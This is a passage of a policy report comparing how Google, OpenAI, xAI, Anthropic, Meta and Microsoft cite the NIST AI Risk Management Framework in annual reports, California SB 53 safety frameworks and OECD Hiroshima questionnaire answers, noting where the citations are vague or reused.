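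Many of these practices are older than the framework or appeared earlier under other headings. Google introduced model cards in a 2019 research paper, and says many of the fields it proposed then are still used across the industry. One of Google's core principles is to pursue projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", and the 2023 update contains a similar test. The 2024 paper already described Google's red teams, filters and staged releases. The risk taxonomy is the only item in the 2025 report that Google says it built on the framework.

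### The seven layers of 2026

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) replaces the four functions with a "multi-layered approach" that has seven parts. It mentions neither NIST nor ISO/IEC 42001. A year earlier, Google listed among its achievements ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace, and Coalfire's "mature" rating of Google Cloud.

Google does not compare its layers with the NIST functions, so the matches in the third column are approximate.

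| Layer in 2026 | What Google does | Nearest NIST function | Google's heading in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Studies current and emerging risks | Map | Map |
| Policies and frameworks | Sets content rules, prohibited uses and its frontier safety policy | Govern | Govern |
| Testing | Evaluates and red-teams models and products | Measure | Measure |
| Mitigation | Trains models to follow policies, adds filters and phases releases | Manage | Manage |
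| Launch review and reporting | Has experts review launches and publishes model cards | Manage, for the release decision | Govern |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Looks for misuse and collects feedback after launch | Measure and Manage | Govern and Manage |
| Governance forums | Approves model releases and advises on long-term risks | Govern | Govern |

Four of the seven layers in the 2026 report closely match the 2025 chapters, and the other three mostly divide up material that Google had put under Govern and Manage, so Google could have kept NIST's headings with little rewriting.

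The layers also organise less of the report than the functions did. The four chapters filled 12 of 17 pages in 2025, while the seven layers share one of 16 pages in 2026, followed by case studies on particular models, tests and partnerships. Four pages cover beneficial uses of AI, such as flood forecasting and screening for eye disease. Readers could therefore spot gaps in Google's risk management more easily in the 2025 report.

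Several practices moved to a new heading each time Google changed its scheme:

| Practice | 2024 paper | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on AI risks | Research | Map | Research |
| Red teaming | Govern | Measure | Testing |
| Model cards | Share | Govern | Launch review and reporting |
| Filters on prompts or outputs | Design | Manage | Mitigation |
| Phased releases | Govern | Manage | Mitigation |
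| Risk taxonomy | Govern | Map | Not mentioned |
| Explainability for users | Share | Manage | Not mentioned |

Red teaming is the clearest example of work that continued after Google dropped the four functions from its report. Google reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, compared with a total of just over 150 in the previous report. It does not say how many exercises found serious problems or led to changes. Google also writes that this work lets it "map risks", so it still uses one of NIST's verbs, but for an activity it had previously placed under Measure.

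The 2026 report omits the systems Google had described under Govern for tracking where data and models come from, as well as the risk taxonomy and the explainability guidelines. These omissions do not show that Google ended the practices. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, referred to "internal risk taxonomies" in its safety policy two months later, so Google evidently still had at least one. There is no similar evidence here about the tracking systems or the explainability guidelines.

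After Google stopped citing the framework, it disclosed more on some points, including the responsibility of executives, which Govern 2.3 covers. In 2025 it wrote that "executive reviewers" assessed launches, without identifying a committee. In 2026 it named Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. It also described an AGI Futures Council, which advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks). The council consists of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

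Google is also more specific about some controls. When Gemini carries out tasks in the Chrome browser, a separate model reviews Gemini's proposed actions and blocks those that do not match the user's intent. The system limits the agent to data related to the task, and a person has to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. For Gemini 3, Google names outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, and refers readers to a separate report on how it tested the model against its capability thresholds. Sorting these details under the NIST functions would add little information.

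### The framework in Google's other documents of 2026

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, also does not mention the NIST AI RMF. Its process has five steps: identify risks, assess them without safeguards, apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether it is acceptable. These steps would fit under Map, Measure and Manage, but Google DeepMind credits other sources, including a UK government paper and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

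In the same policy, Google DeepMind bases its security levels on a scheme from RAND, a US research institute, for protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. It specifies that these levels align with RAND's goals and principles, not with the concrete measures RAND lists as benchmarks. Google's 2025 claim to be "aligned to" the NIST framework is less precise because it has no such explanation.

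In a June 2026 policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI under federal oversight. It suggested that NIST or the new regulator could define frontier models by what they can do, to replace definitions based on the amount of computation used in training. For other safety rules, it pointed to industry best practices, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and US and international standards organisations. The paper did not mention the NIST AI RMF.

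Google still works with NIST. In March 2026, it sent the agency comments on the security of AI agents and called for agent-specific benchmarks, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

Google's cloud business still cites the framework. In its 2026 documentation, Google Cloud lists a set of privacy controls named after NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI profile, among the frameworks that customers can use to check their systems. Its customer guide *Risk tiering AI use case*, from about June 2026, discusses the NIST AI RMF alongside ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Google Cloud also offers a set of recommended AI controls that uses the framework as one of its baselines. Google presents the framework in these documents as something for customers to apply, but does not mention it in its 2026 accounts of its own models.

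### Possible reasons for the change

Google has not explained why it dropped the functions. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, the company's announcement (Richardson and King, 2026), calls the AI Principles Google's "north star" and says that the company's approach has "continued to mature", but does not discuss the new structure.

The change may have been routine, since Google organized its annual reports by pillars in 2022, topics in 2023, phases in 2024, functions in 2025 and layers in 2026. Google's policy page, *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, links to the 2026 report but still presents the four-phase lifecycle from 2024 as the process that guides the company's AI development.

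The report's subject also changed. Google says the 2026 edition focuses on agents and frontier risks, and version 1.0 of the NIST framework has little on either. The report's account of Gemini 3 relies on the capability thresholds in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, for which NIST has no equivalent. But Microsoft also wrote at length about agents in 2026, and it kept the four functions.

New laws on frontier AI may have given Google a reason to explain its risk process outside its annual report. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, argues that the April policy describes risk management more clearly, making it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. It also notes that Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, has not issued a separate compliance framework. This could explain why the annual report describes the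 process more briefly, but Google could still have named NIST in a sentence.

Google may also have dropped the functions for political reasons. The White House told NIST to revise the framework in July 2025, between Google's two reports, and a company might hesitate to organise a report around a text that was about to change. Google has not linked its decision to the revision. Microsoft kept the functions despite the same uncertainty, and Google Cloud continued to recommend the framework to its customers.

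## Safety frameworks written to satisfy new laws

Google left NIST out of its annual report in February 2026, but by then California's SB 53 had given developers a new reason to cite standards. The law requires the largest developers to write safety frameworks that describe, among other things, how they approach national standards. OpenAI and xAI each name the NIST AI RMF once in the documents they wrote to comply, but neither connects it to a particular threshold, release rule or safeguard. Google is also subject to the law, but its safety policy does not name the NIST framework.

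### What SB 53 requires of large developers

Few state bills have dealt with potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and California's SB 53 was the first to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the new bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch".

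The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

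A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, deployment decisions, outside assessment, the security of model weights and incident response. The first is "Incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework. The statute does not name NIST, its AI RMF or any specific standard.

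The clause only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating standards. The statute does not specify which standards, how many, or how much of each, and the Assembly committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A company would have something to describe whether it adopted one standard in full or reviewed several and borrowed a little from each.

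The NIST AI RMF is an obvious choice of "national standard", and ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious choice of international standard. For industry practice, a company can cite the Frontier Model Forum or other developers' safety policies. It can therefore cover the whole clause in one sentence with three names, and xAI did almost exactly that in December 2025.

Another part of SB 53 could give federal guidance more legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chose to report under the designated document would violate SB 53 by failing to follow it. Version 1.0 of the NIST AI RMF is a poor candidate because it sets no reporting deadlines. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an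 imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Legislators reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish a compliant framework, follow its published framework, or report an incident. It also risks a penalty if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it implements its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaching the law.

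A company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little about standards. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer from the first section, wrote in its framework that it meets Govern 1.6, and its inventory turned out to omit half its models. The Attorney General could argue that Larkfield had broken its own rules. If Larkfield had written only that the NIST AI RMF "informed" its approach, the Attorney General would have very little to enforce. OpenAI and xAI do not explain their wording, so this is an inference from the law's incentives, but it fits the loose terms both companies chose.

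SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, which a developer may include in the system card, the document companies publish when they release a model. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It does not have to cover standards in the report, so a system card can satisfy SB 53 without mentioning NIST, and the lack of a citation would be weak evidence of the developer's attitude to the NIST AI RMF.

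### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Some of the same company documents also help developers comply with European law. The EU AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show that it complies in other ways.

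Signatories to the Code have to assess and manage four risks: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They decide whether each risk is acceptable and add safeguards if it is not. They also have to state which kinds of attacker their security should stop, and give evaluators enough access and time (a recommended minimum of 20 business days) to test a model. For most new frontier models, they have to engage independent evaluators. They report serious incidents to the European AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

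The Code is stricter than SB 53 on several of these points and far more specific than the NIST AI RMF. For example, it generally requires signatories to use outside evaluators, whereas Measure 1.3 of the NIST framework allows internal ones.

### How each developer cites the NIST framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. It refers to the NIST AI RMF only once, in the introduction, which describes OpenAI's approach as "informed by" emerging national and international standards, including ISO 42001 and the NIST framework. The same list includes "frontier safety laws in relevant jurisdictions", the nonprofit METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, and industry best practices.

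xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, states that it complies with SB 53. It "references" the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, and states that xAI evaluates these during annual reviews and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, repeats this sentence but omits the Frontier Model Forum.

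By promising annual reviews, xAI makes a claim about its conduct, whereas "references" alone would be only a mention. xAI does not say what a review involves, who carries it out or what any review has changed. The promise is still firmer than OpenAI's "informed by" because it commits xAI to repeating an activity. If xAI held no review for several years, it would arguably be breaking its own framework, but outsiders would struggle to find out because xAI does not promise to publish the results.

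Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, describes the risks the framework covers, its tiers of model capability, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents, but does not mention NIST. The full framework may still cite NIST, so the announcement does not settle how Anthropic answered the standards clause. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification, recorded in its *Voluntary Commitments*, would be a strong answer to the "international standards" part of that clause.

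Google and Meta updated their existing policies after SB 53 took effect. Google's update does not name the NIST AI RMF. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, is the second version of the policy previously called the Frontier AI Framework. The framework describes a process with three stages ("anticipate", "evaluate and mitigate", and "decide") that would fit well under the NIST functions Map, Measure and Manage. But its introduction and its description of this process do not name NIST, and the policy is organised around catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them.

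| Document | Date | Wording on the NIST AI RMF | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announcement of the Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | Not named | No citation |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | "xAI references standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework"; evaluates them in annual reviews | Claimed alignment |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (introduction and description of the process) | 8 April 2026 | Not named | No citation |
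| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Not named | No citation |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards", including NIST's | Claimed alignment |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | The same sentence as in December, with fewer other sources | Claimed alignment |

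Microsoft and Amazon also have frontier safety policies, and both are among the twelve companies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). Microsoft's policy is separate from its Responsible AI Standard, which uses the NIST function names. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers only severe risks, and Amazon presents it as a complement to its broader work on responsible AI. When a company divides its rules this way, a NIST citation in the general programme does not necessarily apply to the policy on severe risks.

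### How far the citation reaches in OpenAI's document

The body of OpenAI's framework is 20 pages long and mentions the NIST AI RMF only on the second page. If the NIST framework shaped the rest in a specific way, its influence would most likely appear in the risk tiers and the rules for accepting risk, since these determine whether OpenAI releases a model.

OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control. For CBRN threats, a model reaches tier 2 when it can meaningfully help novices (people with a basic technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. At tier 3, a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

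In cyber offence, a tier 3 model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation, and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

The Core of the NIST AI RMF has no tiers, so these could not have come directly from it. OpenAI does not cite NIST's generative AI profile as a reason for covering CBRN threats and cybersecurity, though it could have. It attributes its choice of categories to its own research, outside experts, industry bodies, government agencies and legal requirements.

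The table lists the main rules, the sources OpenAI names for them, and the closest NIST subcategories. OpenAI cites no subcategories, so the matches in the last column are this report's own.

| Rule in OpenAI's framework | Source that OpenAI names | Closest NIST item |
|---|---|---|
| Three tiers of capability in each of three risk areas | None | Map 1.5, on documenting risk tolerance |
| Treat a threshold as crossed if tests cannot rule it out, as OpenAI has done with some models | None | None with this rule |
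| Do not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, unless further safeguards reduce it enough | None | Manage 1.1 and Measure 2.6 |
| Maintain an information security programme | ISO 27001 and related standards; SOC 2 audits | Not specific to one item |
| Reassess the framework at least every 12 months | SB 53 and the EU Code | Not specific to one item |

The third rule is the closest match because OpenAI's "acceptable risk levels" serve the same purpose as the risk tolerance in Measure 2.6. But the resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI took the rule from NIST, because "residual risk" is a common term in risk management and the EU Code also calls for deciding whether risk is acceptable.

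In addition to the rule, OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable, including conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Manage 1.1 does not require this documentation. OpenAI also keeps considerable discretion, because it decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

The sentence in the introduction could still be true, because staff may have consulted the NIST AI RMF when they designed OpenAI's review process, and general guidance can influence a document without leaving an obvious trace. But a reader cannot identify what it contributed. In the chapter on security, by contrast, OpenAI names ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor examines whether security controls worked over a period of time. A customer could ask to see the certificate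 or the audit report, but no equivalent document exists for the NIST AI RMF.

The NIST framework could have more influence later. When OpenAI reassesses its own framework, its legal department may consider changes in the law, new capabilities, incidents and "new industry best practices and standards". It would be natural to consider a revised NIST AI RMF, though OpenAI has not promised to adopt any of it.

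### What changed between xAI's two versions

xAI kept its sentence about the NIST AI RMF almost unchanged but rewrote the rest of the document, so comparing the two versions is a small test of how much readers can learn about the company's rules from the citation.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Referenced, with annual reviews | The same |
| Main risk categories | Malicious use and loss of control | CBRN threats, offensive cyber use, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
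| Numerical limits for release | Two | None |
| Possible exception | The benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies | xAI proceeds only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable |
| Security standard | None named | NIST SP 800-171 Rev. 3 |

The first numerical limit in the December version concerned biology and chemistry. xAI had built a set of harmless and restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and could deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The second limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. This is not a demanding standard, but a reader could compare it with a published result.

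xAI did not attribute either limit to NIST. Its one example of integrating standards into benchmarks was to align WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with the consensus among biosecurity experts. That may be a sensible thing to do, but it does not correspond to any particular part of the NIST AI RMF.

The June version contains neither limit. It says that xAI applies acceptance criteria to each risk and reviews the "risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it does not describe any tiers. The quoted phrase is part of two consecutive sentences on accepting risk that also appear word for word in OpenAI's framework, which does have tiers. xAI may have copied the sentences from OpenAI, or both companies may have used a common source.

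In other respects the June version is stricter. It covers manipulation, has a firmer rule on when to proceed, and commits xAI to a full assessment at least once a year. In footnotes, xAI credits the EU Code for its account of manipulation and for the analysis behind its four risk categories. The citation of the NIST AI RMF stayed the same even though xAI's framework became weaker in some places and stronger in others. Readers can therefore learn very little from the citation about which rules xAI had in force at either date.

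### The framework and NIST's security standards

A company that cites NIST may be referring to something other than the AI RMF, and xAI has cited the agency in three different ways. Its June framework newly cites Special Publication 800-171, NIST's security requirements for organisations outside the federal government that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. xAI says it adopted its information security standards "based on" revision 3 of this publication and supports them with SOC 2 Type II evaluations.

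This citation is more informative than the one to the AI RMF because SP 800-171 contains specific requirements on subjects such as access control, and NIST publishes procedures for assessing them. The phrase "based on" leaves xAI some room to depart from the text, but an assessor with access to the company could check which requirements it meets. SP 800-171 is narrower than the AI RMF, however, because it covers security, which can prevent someone from stealing a model's weights but does not show whether the model is safe to release.

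In the December version, xAI also named NIST as a source of expertise, saying it had worked with specialists at SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC to identify critical steps in developing biological and chemical weapons. These steps included evading controls on the supply of materials and altering a pathogen to make it more dangerous. AI-powered filters scanned users' conversations for these steps and blocked answers that could help someone carry them out.

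If xAI's account is accurate, people at NIST helped to shape a working safeguard. Neither version describes as close a connection between the NIST AI RMF and practice, and xAI omitted the collaboration from the June text. Simply counting mentions of "NIST" in the two documents would treat this collaboration, the security standard and the sentence about the AI RMF as the same kind of evidence.

### Before and after the law

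The companies had frontier safety policies before California required them. The California Legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of such frameworks as an industry best practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the versions in place that year: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May, Meta's framework of July, xAI's of August and Google DeepMind's of September. All five predate Newsom's signing of the bill, though Google DeepMind's does so by only a week.

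The central method, setting capability thresholds for severe risks, also predates the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, already required stronger safeguards when models reached thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous research. Google DeepMind likewise based its September 2025 policy on identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks, and said the "broader conversation" about frontier safety frameworks had informed it.

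OpenAI and Anthropic kept their older policies when they wrote new documents to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and says the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. Anthropic says much of its compliance framework reflects practices it has followed for years. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) remains voluntary, and the company has revised it twice since SB 53 took effect. At both companies, most of the substance of the compliance document came from the voluntary policy, so a reference to NIST in the compliance document is poor evidence of where the voluntary policy came from.

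The sentence about standards is the part most plausibly added because of SB 53. OpenAI refers to "national and international" standards and then to "industry best practices", the statute's three categories in the same order. In December, xAI gave one example of each: the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Frontier Model Forum. Both companies wrote these documents to comply with the same clause, so the shared pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

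The standards clause had a similar effect on a template from METR, which specialises in evaluating AI models. METR published an example safety framework in August 2025, based mainly on the EU Code, and revised it in November, after California had passed SB 53. The revised version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), adds a sentence stating that the framework aims to meet or exceed the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53, with a footnote quoting the standards clause. METR evidently added the sentence because of the clause, but it cited two sets of legal rules and did not use the NIST AI RMF.

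SB 53 gives companies an occasion to cite the NIST AI RMF, and some have done so, but it does not compel them to. Google is the best example of a company that did not. Google DeepMind revised its policy three and a half months after the law took effect without citing NIST. It credited other developers' policies, which are reasonable examples of industry practice.

SB 53 is the most likely reason for the wording of OpenAI's and xAI's references to the NIST AI RMF, because the wording matches the statute. But either company could have referred to the framework before the law and then reworded the reference to match it. There were also other pressures at the time, including the EU Code and customers who wanted familiar standards. The match in wording therefore doesn't establish when either company first used the framework, or whether it ever did.

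The comparison also provides no evidence that the citation changed what the companies do. Neither OpenAI nor xAI identifies a test, threshold or approval step that it introduced or altered because of the NIST AI RMF. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Companies can mostly comply with such laws by documenting what they already do, so there may be few changes to find.

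Later disclosures may provide better evidence. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI has also promised to record material updates in a changelog. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require more detailed frameworks, according to Kodama and Chen. If NIST completes its revision and a developer changes a threshold or release rule in response, the developer will have to publish its reasons and could name NIST among them.

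## Answers to the OECD questionnaire and guidance for customers

Companies choose what to cover in their annual reports, and even SB 53 leaves them a good deal of choice, so it is hard to compare how they cite the NIST AI RMF. Comparison is easier with the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income democracies. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all answered the same questions in April 2025. Google and OpenAI cited the NIST AI RMF as an influence on their own practice. Microsoft cited it as a document the company had helped develop, and Anthropic did not name it.

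### How the questionnaire works

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency and issued a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code, and the OECD opened its questionnaire in February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that committed to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

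The original version of the OECD questionnaire has seven sections. The first two cover identifying, evaluating and managing risks. The others cover public reporting, governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. Companies answered most questions in their own words and at any length.

The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. Each company is solely responsible for the accuracy of its answers, and taking part does not certify that the company follows the code. An answer is therefore no more reliable than a statement in the company's own annual report.

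AI companies also helped shape the questions. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* acknowledges that leading AI developers informed the original design. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft says it worked in the task force that developed version 2.0. Consulting developers made sense because they know which information they can realistically disclose, but they may also have steered the questions away from points they would prefer to leave vague.

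Twenty organisations had taken part by June 2025 and 25 by May 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. All five companies below have submitted at least once.

| Company | First report published | Later report published |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
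| Google | 18 April 2025 | Probably 2 October 2026 |
| Amazon | 31 October 2025 | None by 19 November 2026 |

xAI and Meta do not appear on the OECD's list. Amazon's report is 23 pages long, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. It came out a month after the OECD had published its analysis of the first 20 submissions, so the OECD's findings about that group do not cover Amazon. In May 2026 Amazon pledged to report again using version 2.0.

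### How four developers say they identify risks

Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submitted their first answers within three days of one another, each under the title *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The first question is how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks.

Google answers with its risk taxonomy, which it says builds on "industry guidelines such as" the NIST AI RMF. It then turns to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds called critical capability levels. Google runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Google cites NIST's framework for the taxonomy but not for these thresholds or tests.

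Later in the same section, the OECD asks which technical standards or best practices the company uses or helps to develop for assessing risk. Google does not cite the NIST AI RMF in its answer, although this was an obvious place to do so. It describes its work with industry bodies such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and says it contributed to ISO/IEC 42001.

OpenAI sorts risks by type, such as security or compliance, and rates each by its likelihood and potential impact. It then uses set thresholds to classify the risk as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable. OpenAI describes acceptable risks as "within tolerance", which is close to the language of Map 1.5, but does not disclose the tolerance.

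OpenAI says the general principles behind this process are "aligned with ISO 27001 and NIST". "NIST" here probably does not mean the AI RMF, because ISO 27001 is an information security standard and OpenAI cites NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, later in the same document. OpenAI also separates these general principles from its "AI-specific considerations", which it attributes to its own Preparedness Framework and scorecards.

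In the section on governance, OpenAI lists the AI RMF as one of five standards and guidelines with which its programmes "align". It says these standards inform "the design of controls" and the structure of its governance documents and training. Taken literally, this is the strongest claim about the NIST framework in the four submissions, because it implies that the framework affected working safeguards. But OpenAI does not identify any control that the framework affected. The list also includes ISO/IEC 42001, which OpenAI describes as "currently under review for future alignment", so the claim covers at least one standard it had not yet adopted.

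A year later, in the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, OpenAI described its approach only as "informed by" standards such as NIST's. The wording may be softer because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking that framework, whereas the OECD has no comparable power over questionnaire answers. Different teams may also have written the two documents, which could explain the difference instead.

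Microsoft begins its first answer with a governance programme to "map, measure, and manage risks". When it describes testing, it restates the OECD's phrase "risk identification and evaluation" as "mapping and measurement". It does not credit NIST in either answer. It names the AI RMF only when discussing standards, where it says it contributed to the framework's development "by providing feedback on drafts". Microsoft therefore had an opportunity to influence the text, but it does not claim here to follow the framework.

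A search of these answers for "NIST" would therefore find Microsoft's comments on the drafts but miss the passages where it uses NIST's terms to describe its own work. Those passages are more relevant to how the company operates, although it had already used the same terms in its 2024 annual report.

Microsoft also explains some of its methods for measuring risk. One AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the system under test, and another grades the conversations according to instructions from human experts. Staff compare these grades with human ones and adjust the instructions. Microsoft cautions that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. Readers learn more from these details than from a statement that Microsoft "measures" risk, because they can see where errors might enter.

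Anthropic answers most questions by referring readers to its Transparency Hub, the part of its website that covers its models and voluntary commitments. Its answers never mention NIST. On its use of standards, it refers readers to a section of the Hub, as well as to its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Trust Center, which details its security certifications. Those pages could cite the NIST AI RMF, so the framework's absence from the answers is only weak evidence that Anthropic does not use it. In one of the few answers it wrote out in full, on staff training, Anthropic says all staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy when they join.

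| Company | How its answers cite the NIST AI RMF | Strength | Other sources it cites on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | As an example of the guidelines behind its risk taxonomy | Claimed alignment | Frontier Safety Framework, industry bodies, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| OpenAI | In a list of standards with which its programmes align | Claimed alignment | Preparedness Framework, ISO 27001, SOC 2 |
| Microsoft | As a document on which it commented in draft | Mention | Responsible AI Standard, Frontier Governance Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 |
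| Anthropic | Not named | No citation | Responsible Scaling Policy, Transparency Hub |

For severe risks, all four companies rely on their own frontier safety policies. OpenAI, for example, requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with a "High" capability score, and before it further develops one with a "Critical" score. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk under its policy that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Neither company attributes these rules to the NIST AI RMF, although Microsoft's is close to a passage in the first part of the framework. NIST says there that development and deployment should stop when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, until these can be sufficiently managed.

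NIST also competed with other outside influences. Commenting on the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) noted an emphasis on EU legislation as a source of companies' approaches to governance.

### Repeated text in Google's and Microsoft's answers

Google took its answer about the taxonomy almost word for word from its annual report of two months earlier.

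| Detail | Annual report, February 2025 | OECD answer, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google built | A taxonomy of potential AI risks | The same |
| Role of the NIST AI RMF | The taxonomy builds on it | The taxonomy builds on guidelines "such as" it |
| Other basis | Google's experience with its AI models and applications | The same |
| Purpose | To show which risks matter for a given launch | The same |

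In the PDF copy of the answers (Google, 2025), the answer about the taxonomy links to page 8 of the annual report, and later answers link to other pages of the report.

The annual report, the web version of the answers and the PDF all make the same claim about one internal tool, and the later versions add no detail about what Google took from NIST. A researcher counting documents that name the NIST AI RMF should therefore treat them as one piece of evidence, not three. A company has good reason to reuse text that its lawyers and experts have already approved, and doing so keeps its answers consistent.

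Microsoft probably reused text as well. In one answer, it measures the growth of its responsible AI staff "since the publication of the 2024 transparency report", a starting point that makes more sense in the next annual report than in an OECD questionnaire. Microsoft said in the same answers that it planned to publish that next report the following month.

### Changes in version 2.0

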